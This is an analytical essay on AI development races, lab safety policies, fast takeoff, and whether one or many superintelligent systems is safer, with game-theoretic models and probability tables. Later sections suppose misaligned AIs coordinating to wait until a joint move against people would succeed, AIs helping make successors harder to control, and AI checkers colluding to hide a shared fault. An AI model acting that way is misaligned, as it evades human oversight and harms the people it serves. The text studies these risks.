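Gan's estimate of how much the contest contributes to the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on which of two problems is removed first. If the contest is removed first, by making the prize independent of speed, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%.

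The order matters because the two problems make each other worse. A lab that considers only a third of the danger it creates will accept three times as much danger for the same chance of winning.

Many of the inputs are assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months, the three labs and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses a fourth figure from that example, a 40% risk under strict regulation, to set how quickly safety research reduces risk. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and that the prize is worth half of what the industry stands to gain, then sets the strength of the contest to whatever value makes the labs choose that pace. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this hard, but not whether they do race.

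The results change a lot if racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The common rule then reduces the risk to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the gap on average. Below a risk of about 12%, discounting and the danger that labs impose on one another are enough to push them past the assumed pace without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan notes that an estimate for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than one covering every possible future.

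The productivity of safety research matters even more. If researchers learned nothing over time, delay would only prolong the danger. Racing labs and labs under a common rule would both go as fast as they could, and a lab would have no reason to take more care just because it had no rivals.

### What one careful lab can achieve

In Gan's main scenario, a lab that slows down on its own achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the improvement if all three slowed down. The other two labs are still racing each other, and either can cause a catastrophe that destroys the careful lab as well.

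Spending more on safety helps, but it doesn't end the race. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the labs would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so the labs would have as much to gain from racing as before.

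The labs would also slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring all of them closer to danger, so each would choose the same pace as under a common rule. In principle, then, having no lead can improve safety in the way an enormous lead is supposed to. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research private, and their findings also reach foreign rivals.

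Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reached a similar conclusion about the number of companies. They assume that firms divide a fixed pool of resources, whereas Gan gives each new lab its own computing power. The more firms share the pool, the more of it goes to speed and the less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

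They also found a critical number of firms below which each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. When there are more firms than this, they keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative, because a rival's catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety reverses at the critical number. According to the University of Chicago's summary of the work, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because each has room to pursue both speed and safety.

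The two models differ somewhat on how rivals respond when one firm shows restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if one firm makes a convincing commitment to do so. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with their existing business, and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. With Gan's own figures, rivals don't react.

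In all three models, working on safety slows a developer down and finishing first brings a reward. These assumptions make it almost inevitable that competition will reduce safety in the models, so their agreement isn't strong evidence that it does so in reality. Strong evidence would have to come from studying real developers.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a commitment that many people had understood as a promise to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Its reasoning closely resembles the models of competition between developers. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely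 enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic's old promise had an escape clause from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended this to any rival about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always warned that key commitments might change if other developers didn't make similar ones.

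Williams and Freund describe the 2026 change as a new starting point for Anthropic's future safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strong ones and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals didn't follow. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't reduce any protections already in place.

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the change besides competition. It said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that government action had been slow, and that some security measures might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Removing every rival would not make the tests clearer or the security problem easier. A company also has an interest in blaming its competitors for a decision that helps it commercially.

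The most direct evidence for the second premise is a promise in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could replace its whole research staff or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and if clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

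Anthropic says it would use a lead over its competitors to work on safety. The promise is untested, and Anthropic would judge for itself whether the conditions applied. Clear evidence about competitors' private models would also be hard to get, particularly while the visible gaps between developers are so small. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. In a later announcement about legal compliance,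 OpenAI called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

Such reasoning is common in the industry. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, found that the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon considered the risk of their models relative to that of competitors' models. Some policies allowed a company to weaken its safeguards if a rival had already released a similar model with weaker ones.

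This makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second model that gives the same help may add little danger. It makes much less sense for alignment, because one company's misaligned AI doesn't make another's any less dangerous.

Comparisons with rivals can also let standards slip without anyone noticing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that total risk may rise if companies keep measuring themselves against a changing baseline. An AI company that promises only to be a little safer than its riskiest competitor sets no absolute limit on risk. Britain's nuclear industry does set absolute limits, and treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

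### When competition raises standards

Rivals can also push one another to be more careful. Anthropic hoped that its 2023 safety policy would start a "race to the top", and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters, similar to Anthropic's, that block help with biological weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published safety policies. The principles behind these policies have since influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

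The spread of these safety policies is hard to explain if competition only makes companies careless. But governments and public opinion may deserve some of the credit, and much of this account comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in believing that its example mattered. Publishing a policy also doesn't ensure that a company's models are safe.

Anthropic's current policy includes promises that could raise safety standards. The company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that it is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost. If every competitor with highly capable AI can make a strong argument that its risks are contained, Anthropic promises to match their overall level of protection, delaying its own models if necessary.

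Whether competition helps or harms safety seems to depend largely on how far a safety measure would set a company back against its rivals. Companies copied policies and filters, which didn't make them fall behind. Anthropic said it had introduced its current protections alone at a reasonable cost, but it dropped the commitment that could have required it to stop while others continued. These are only a handful of cases, but they fit the idea of an alignment tax, where competition matters most when making AI safe would put a developer at a large disadvantage.

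Having no close rivals would therefore help a project most if alignment took a lot of effort. If alignment instead required many improvements that each took little effort, the project would have nobody to copy them from and less reason to worry about looking careless by comparison.

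## How the prospect of a decisive lead affects the race beforehand

A project far ahead of its rivals has time to be careful. But before any project pulls ahead, several may be competing for the lead. If they all expect a fast takeoff to leave a single winner, each has a stronger reason to hurry. The most serious objection to the second premise is that the prospect of a safe lead could make projects more reckless while they compete for it.

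Much of the alignment work has to happen before the lead is secure. Before the takeoff, a project with a three-month lead would lose first place if it spent six months on a safety programme. After a fast takeoff, it could run the programme without losing its lead, but the system would already have become superintelligent with whatever alignment it had when the takeoff began.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it during the takeoff to gain time for alignment work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that he assumed that China wouldn't attack first and that the American government would see safety as an important goal. The plan also requires a takeoff slow enough to interrupt.

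### Why decisive races are more dangerous

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race decisive if a small lead in performance gives a large chance of winning. The abstract of an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the main result that more decisive races are "weakly more dangerous under most parameter values". "Weakly" means that the danger rises or stays the same.

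Their model extends the one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the best performance always wins. Performance is still capability minus safety level, but luck now also affects who wins. A state that leads by d in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is zero, each state has an even chance of winning, whatever its performance. As m grows, the result approaches that of the older model, where any lead guarantees a win.

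The more decisive a lead is, the more a state gains by cutting corners on safety. When two states have equal performance, a state that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about a quarter of a percentage point if decisiveness (m) is 1, and by about 12 points if m is 50. The extra danger is the same in both cases.

Suppose evenly matched states know each other's capability, and each considers losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1, in the earlier notation). Each state's expected payoff is then its safety level s times its chance of winning. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by εm/4, which raises the expected payoff by sεm/4. It also makes the state's AI more dangerous by ε, which matters in the half of cases where the state wins, so it lowers the expected payoff by ε/2. The two effects are equal when s = 2/m, so each state chooses that safety level, or complete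 safety (s = 1) if 2/m is greater than 1.

The table compares that close race with one in which the leader is a full point ahead in capability.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster, equal capability | Risk of disaster, one state a full point ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 8% |
| 5 | 62% | 60% | 17% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 18% |
| 50 | 99% | 96% | 8% |

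When projects are evenly matched, greater decisiveness sharply increases the risk. When the gap is wide, decisiveness matters much less, and the risk is lower at m = 50 than at m = 10, because the laggard has almost no chance of winning and the leader can take nearly full precautions. The second premise describes the wide-gap case in the last column, but a project that starts level with its rivals must first race them as an equal, which is the case in the column before it.

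A race is decisive to the extent that a small lead is likely to win it. This is separate from a decisive strategic advantage, which concerns how much the winner gets. A fast takeoff could increase both, since a few weeks' head start might be enough to win and to leave the loser unable to resist the winner. But if the takeoff depends on a discovery that any of several projects might happen to make, a small lead would be a poor predictor of who will win. The race would then be less decisive, and each project would gain less by cutting corners.

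Emery-Xu and colleagues see the same pattern in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It spent heavily on the Manhattan Project, which later went ahead with the first test despite lingering worries about igniting the atmosphere. The United States had also entered the war by then, so growing confidence was only one reason for its haste.

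### What happens when rivals can see each other's progress

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart, they compete less, but if they are close, both cut safety drastically to win. Which effect is stronger depends on decisiveness (m). In one example with high enmity, revealing capabilities made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

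The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that they were behind in a close race. President Eisenhower had been content to let the American satellite programme proceed slowly, but he then made it a priority, and the first American satellite reached orbit four months after Sputnik.

The race to build long-range missiles happened despite secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal without offering proof, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40.

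AI companies could do good or harm by publishing their progress. OpenAI and Anthropic are close together in the race, so if they think a small lead will decide the outcome, seeing each other's results gives both a reason to hurry. Openness is less worrying if they think luck will play a large part.

### Why a fast takeoff makes AI a race

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that AI is a race in the strict sense only if takeoff is hard, meaning fast and abrupt. Electricity and the car made Edison and Benz rich, but neither let one country dominate the others, and every developed country now has both. Even in military technology, a country that falls behind usually has only slightly worse aircraft. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. AI would be like nuclear weapons only if crossing some threshold set off runaway self-improvement.

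Alexander thinks alignment would be close to hopeless in a fast takeoff, because developers would have no chance to correct a system at one level before it reached a far higher one. People who expect a fast takeoff have a reason to race, but they also have the most reason to worry about what they are racing to build. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology need not worry about coming second. Alexander would still want a developer that had worked out how to align AI to finish first, but he wrote that nobody yet knew how.

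The division is a little too simple, because Kokotajlo's work suggests that a lead might become decisive over several years, and governments compete hard for military advantages much smaller than a decisive lead. But anyone who defends the second premise by pointing to a fast takeoff has accepted the one scenario in which Alexander thinks the race is real.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about states. The case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would defeat its own purpose.

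If superintelligence could overwhelm every army on Earth, it could also overwhelm the army of the state that built it, so losing control would be as bad as losing a war. Losing control would also be more likely. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities improved too fast for rivals to keep up or intervene, and that speed would leave the least time to develop new methods of control.

Well-informed rivals would see all this coming and treat the project as a threat to their survival. If they could steal its research, the leader would lose its lead. If they couldn't, they might attack. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

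- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is little reason to race them.
- It keeps its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips, power stations and researchers.
- Its rivals think they can still win, which means the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

A lead long enough for careful alignment work may also be long enough to provoke an attack by rivals, which complicates the argument that a fast takeoff makes alignment easier. Shortening the lead enough to reassure rivals would leave the project little time to be careful.

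### Whether shared danger would stop the race

Katzke and Futerman are fairly hopeful about cooperation. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. They chose the numbers to show the structure of the problem, so the low threshold isn't an estimate.

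In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion by modeling a later stage of the race, when both sides are close to deploying AGI. The AI is aligned with probability π. If it is aligned, whoever deploys it first gets a prize worth V, and if it is not, both sides lose D. Deployment costs I.

Suppose π is 0.8, V is 10, D is 100 and I is 1. Going first is worth (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 100) − 1, or −13. Letting the rival go first is worth −(0.2 × 100), or −20. Going first therefore has a large expected loss, but it is still 7 points better than letting the rival do so. If the disaster is twice as bad, the two figures become −33 and −40, and the difference is still 7 because the disaster harms both sides whoever goes first.

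Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With these numbers, it runs from 1.25 to about 26. Doubling the loss from a disaster extends it to about 51, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which a rational player makes a losing bet.

Confidence in its own safety work gives a developer another reason to race. If it thinks its AI has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 70%, then in its view going first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. The worse the disaster would be, the stronger this reason becomes. A company founded out of concern about AI risk could reason this way and race harder than one that never thought about the risk.

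These results depend on the rival deploying even if the other side holds back. If one side's restraint led the other to hold back too, both would avoid the disaster, and its size would matter a great deal. Tan's model therefore describes the last stage of a race better than the years before it.

The results also depend on the winner taking nearly everything. If the loser were guaranteed 40% of the prize, the minimum prize that makes deployment worthwhile would rise from 1.25 to 6.25. If the two sides shared the prize equally, neither would gain by going first. In Gan's model, too, most of the speed comes from competition for the prize. A binding promise to share the benefits could therefore slow the race where warnings about the danger might not.

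### Sabotage and attack

A state that expects to lose the race can also try to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman consider cyberattacks and strikes on data centres or chip factories, which would have to happen before the project was finished. In one war game they cite, countries that had fallen behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

Rivals could act on fear of a decisive lead even if that fear is mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a decisive advantage over a nuclear power would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which would be technically very demanding. Foreign governments might still fear that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which could tempt them into preventive conflict.

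Some strategists hope to use this threat to create stability. Under "mutually assured AI malfunction", no state builds superintelligence because its rivals would wreck the attempt, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks or physical strikes if necessary. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that such deterrence would slow both sides down, so the prospect of a decisive lead wouldn't always speed up development.

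But they also warn that better security could make the arrangement dangerous. If projects became too well protected to hack or sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The secrecy and security that let a leader keep its lead would then leave its rivals without milder options.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. However, the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. An AI race could also lead to war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

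The United States also has no clear policy for discouraging such attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls this a significant gap and recommends committing in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. Without such a policy, a rival planning sabotage would have to guess how the United States would react.

A company far ahead of other companies might not be under much less pressure to hurry, because it would still have a reason to finish before a hostile state could interfere.

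### When the objection would be weaker

Developers would cut corners to win a fast takeoff only if they saw it coming, and in late 2026 AI developers probably do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a road map to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

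Governments' expectations are harder to determine. President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that isn't a forecast of a takeoff lasting days, and his administration has loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to start trying. Surprise therefore does little to prevent racing between companies, and somewhat more to prevent an all-out race between states.

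The objection would also weaken if the leader were already too far ahead to catch. In Tan's model, a leader has no need to rush if it can verify that its rival is a long way from deploying. This no longer holds once the rival is close enough to deploy something unsafe before the leader finishes. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with little capability holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of research suggests that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high.

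No developer is that far ahead in late 2026. The visible gaps are months long, and the leading company has changed within the past two years. A hidden lead wouldn't slow the race either, because rivals who didn't know about it would keep competing.

Fear of disaster could also hold rivals back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both consider the catastrophe bad enough compared with the value of winning, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. At lower levels of fear, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. If they fear the catastrophe less than losing, and are nearly level, both race.

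The bigger the winner's advantage, the more afraid competitors must be before they will stop. Uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause more attractive. A widely expected fast takeoff with a single winner makes a pause harder to sustain because it combines a large advantage with little of that uncertainty, and this counts against the case for speed.

Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the people polled don't decide whether to race, and Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

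A government that fears losing control of superintelligence might still build it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, it goes ahead. It would stop if it came to fear its own system more, or if it could verify that China was unlikely to build one. As of late 2026, the two countries have no agreement that would let either verify this about the other.

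## One aligned system or many competing ones

The third premise is that fewer powerful systems leave fewer ways to fail. The case for it rests mostly on counting the chances for something to go wrong, but one argument concerns the technical problem of alignment. An AI with powerful rivals may have to be much more capable than one without them, and still be safe.

### How capable an aligned system has to be

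A reader argued in a 2018 comment on Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a fast takeoff makes alignment easier. Designing an aligned AI probably means giving up some capability for safety. After a fast takeoff, the first aligned AI needs only enough capability to stop anyone from building a misaligned one, and its strongest opponents are humans. After a sufficiently slow takeoff, several superintelligences compete, and some of them are probably misaligned. An aligned AI then has to be capable enough to compete with them while remaining safe.

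A reply agreed that neither scenario is strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast. Because the real world will probably be messier than either scenario, the reply recommended looking for plans that work in several simple scenarios instead of collecting plans that each work in one. For example, an AI built for the fast scenario might be strong enough to restrain human developers but helpless against a rival superintelligence that appeared three months later.

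Competition makes the technical problem harder because it limits how much capability an AI can give up for safety, a loss known as the alignment tax. Suppose an AI would score 100 on some measure of capability without any safety measures, and needs 50 to stop people from building others. If it has no rivals, its developers can use a safety method that halves its score. If it has to compete with a misaligned AI that scores 100, the same method might leave it too weak to survive. Researchers would then need a method that lowers the score by perhaps 5%, and they may know of several that lower it by 50% but none that lower it by only 5%.

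One such method is to have a person approve every important decision, which slows the AI down. This could work well if no rival could take advantage of the delay, but a system that waits an hour for permission would usually lose to an AI that acts in seconds.

The argument assumes that the first system to take off is aligned. In *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?*, a 2021 forum discussion, the user steve2152 pointed out that a low alignment tax matters in a fast takeoff too. Only some organisations will accept the tax, and the lower it is, the more likely one of them is to win. A fast takeoff reduces how capable an aligned system needs to be only after that system has won. In a slow takeoff, a low tax matters because many organisations have to be persuaded to accept it. They might agree to 1%, particularly since they have their own reasons to want AI that stays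 under control.

### The arithmetic of many systems

Suppose ten developers each build a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of being aligned, and that the ten outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten are aligned is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one misaligned superintelligence is enough to ruin everything, the risk of ruin is about 65% with ten systems, compared with 10% with one.

Suppose alignment is so difficult that each of ten systems has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If one aligned superintelligence could protect everyone from the other nine, ten systems would be far better than one with a 90% chance of failing.

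If each system has a probability p of being aligned, a single system is safe with probability p. With n independent systems, the chance of safety is pⁿ if all of them have to be aligned, which is at most p, and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ if one is enough, which is at least p. Whether having more systems is safer therefore depends on how many aligned ones it takes to restrain the rest.

| Chance that each system is aligned | One system | Ten systems, all must be aligned | Ten systems, six must be | Ten systems, three must be | Ten systems, one is enough |
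|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 7% | 65% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 38% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A small change in how many aligned systems are needed can reverse the answer. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten systems are much safer than one when a single aligned system can protect everybody, but slightly more dangerous when it takes three. If each has a 90% chance, ten are safer than one when eight aligned systems can restrain the other two (there is a 93% chance that at least eight are aligned), but more dangerous when it takes nine to restrain one (74%).

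The extra practice that a slow takeoff allows may not be enough if any failure is fatal. To match one rushed system with an 80% chance of being aligned, each of ten systems would need about a 98% chance, or roughly a ninth of the single system's failure rate.

In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein try to work out how likely a single dominant AI is, given that at least one strategic, power-seeking AGI exists. They call this the polarity problem. They first ask whether people would be better off with one dominant AI or many. They compare a large population of superintelligences, about a tenth of them aligned, with a single one that has a 10% chance of being aligned. They think people would probably do better with the large population, because some of its members would be on their side. Even if most of the AIs were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining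 a coalition, as small countries do.

A large population of systems makes the outcome more predictable, but not necessarily better. If 1,000 independent systems each have a 10% chance of being aligned, the aligned share will nearly always be between 8% and 12%. People are then almost certainly safe if an aligned share of 5% is enough to protect them, and almost certainly unsafe if it takes 20%. In the second case, a single system would have given them a better chance of safety, at 10%.

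Bargaining could help a minority of aligned AIs too weak to win a fight. Beren Millidge suggests in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that several AIs might agree to share the universe in proportion to their power. If the aligned AIs held a tenth of the power, people could get roughly a tenth of an enormous future instead of a 10% chance of all of it. Most people would surely prefer the tenth, provided the other AIs kept to the agreement.

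Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer many systems, with war as the main exception. A long conflict between superintelligences could kill human bystanders, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They accept that if such a conflict is likely enough, gambling once on a single system could be safer, but they don't estimate how likely a war would be.

### Systems that fail together

All these figures assume that each system's alignment is independent of the others', which is unlikely. Training a leading model costs far more than running a copy of it, so a developer has good reason to run many copies of one model, and most other organisations will rent it. A rival that trains its own model has good reason to copy a method that has already worked, since a failed training run is expensive. If AIs help design their successors, they may pass on their faults.

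Alignment may still vary between versions of the same general model, because developers train it further on different data for different jobs. If this training changes an AI's aims, two versions could differ a lot, but if it only directs an already capable system to a particular task, both would probably keep any misaligned aim the original model had.

Suppose that half the time all ten systems succeed or fail together, and half the time their outcomes are independent. If each has a 90% chance of being aligned, the probability that all ten are aligned is 62%, up from 35% under full independence, so correlation makes extra systems less dangerous when any failure is fatal. If each has only a 10% chance, the probability that at least one is aligned falls from 65% to 38%, so extra systems also help less when people are counting on one of them to succeed.

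In late 2026, different developers' alignment failures seem closer to correlated than independent. The leading developers train their models in broadly similar ways, and OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have made the same large improvement about a year apart. If their methods have a common flaw, reducing the number of developers from ten to one won't remove it. A slow takeoff gives more time to find the flaw before it does serious damage.

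Similar misaligned systems might also find it easier to cooperate against people. A lone misaligned AI that expects its developer to replace it might act too early and get caught, which would warn everyone. If its replacement will have the same aims, it has less reason to hurry, and a group of such systems could wait until they were likely to succeed together. But similarity doesn't guarantee cooperation, because even two identical AIs would be rivals if each wanted resources for itself.

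### More developers, more decisions

A dangerous release can also result from an honest mistake about safety. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that would affect all the others. It shows that if each person acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

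This happens because developers' judgements vary, and the most optimistic developer effectively makes the decision. If nine developers think a model is too dangerous to release and the tenth thinks it is safe, the tenth can release its own version, and the other nine cannot prevent this by holding back.

If each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one of ten independent developers will do so is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With twenty developers, it is about 64%. This is good evidence for the third premise, because the risk rises with the number of developers even if none of them is greedy, reckless or in a hurry.

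The curse is weaker if developers share the same information, since they are then more likely to make the same mistakes, and it matters less if others can contain a bad release. There are also ways to reduce it without having only one developer. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If every release needed a second developer to agree that it was safe, the 40% risk in the example would fall to about 9%. Competing companies might not accept that rule, especially if a rival could use it to delay their products.

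A fast takeoff doesn't avoid the curse, either. It prevents later developers from making a bad decision, but somebody has to decide to start the takeoff, and there may still be ten projects at that point. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe enough, there is again a 40% chance that at least one will start. The project that ends up in control is then disproportionately likely to have overestimated its system's safety.

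### Whether competition favours systems that serve people less

Competition might make AI systems misaligned even if all of them were aligned at first. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection acts on anything that competes and varies, including AI. Species that look after themselves usually have an advantage over species that make sacrifices for others. AI agents may likewise be more likely to survive if they pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

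*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI can have such a trait without wanting power. For example, it might help people build more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. The developer gets a better product, but people lose some control over what goes on inside it. If many developers make the same choice, AI could become so embedded in society that people can't reverse its influence.

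In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge imagines a distant future in which some AIs put all their effort into settling space, while others put in slightly less because they are also helping people. The first group would spread faster and eventually control most resources. Millidge also worries that the aims of AIs that keep learning from one another might drift more or less at random, and that almost any random change would take those aims further from what people want.

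A larger alignment tax makes selection work faster. Suppose misaligned systems start with control of 1% of AI resources. The aligned systems double their resources each period, while the misaligned ones, which have no alignment tax, grow by a factor of 2.2. The misaligned systems would control half of all resources after about 48 periods. If each period lasts a year, people have nearly half a century to notice and respond, but if it lasts a month, they have four years. If the misaligned systems grow by a factor of 2.02, an advantage of only 1%, they take about 460 periods to reach half.

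One objection is that people do much of the selecting among AIs, as they did with dogs. Wolves that tolerated people became dogs because people fed and bred them, and dogs now greatly outnumber wolves. Similarly, AI companies decide which models to train, copy and retire, and a model that ignores its users' wishes will lose customers. As long as people control how AIs reproduce, selection could favour systems that serve them well.

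The objection is strongest for traits that customers can see and care about, such as whether a dog bites its owner. However, a customer may be happy with an AI that is helpful today but makes its successors harder to control, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Breeders have also made many dogs unhealthy by selecting for their looks.

Competition also varies with the number of systems. Millidge distinguishes an "AI oligopoly", with a few large AIs, from a world with an almost unlimited number. Three large companies with healthy profits could each afford to make their AI 10% less productive for the sake of safety. In a market with thousands of nearly identical AIs and almost no profit, an AI that gave up the same 10% might go out of business. The selection argument is therefore a reason to avoid uncontrolled copying among large numbers of AIs, but a much weaker reason to prefer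 one project to three.

A single AI wouldn't face this competition. But it would still have to keep its aims intact while redesigning itself, possibly many times during a fast takeoff, and if those aims changed for the worse, no other system could resist it.

### Whether several AIs could check and contain one another

A single dominant system is a single point of failure. Suppose it has a 10% chance of being misaligned and nobody else can notice. If an independent AI inspected its work and had an 80% chance of catching the problem in time, the chance of an undetected failure would fall to 2%. The second AI would still help, but much less, if it were prone to the same flaw. If there were an even chance, whenever the first AI is misaligned, that the second is misaligned for the same reason and doesn't report the problem, the chance of an undetected failure would be 6%.

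A single project could build a second AI to check the first, so some of the benefits of checking don't require several projects. However, the same people would probably train both, with similar data and methods. AIs from unrelated developers are more likely to have different faults and less likely to conspire. Getting one to inspect the other could be harder, though, because companies don't like showing their most valuable systems to competitors.

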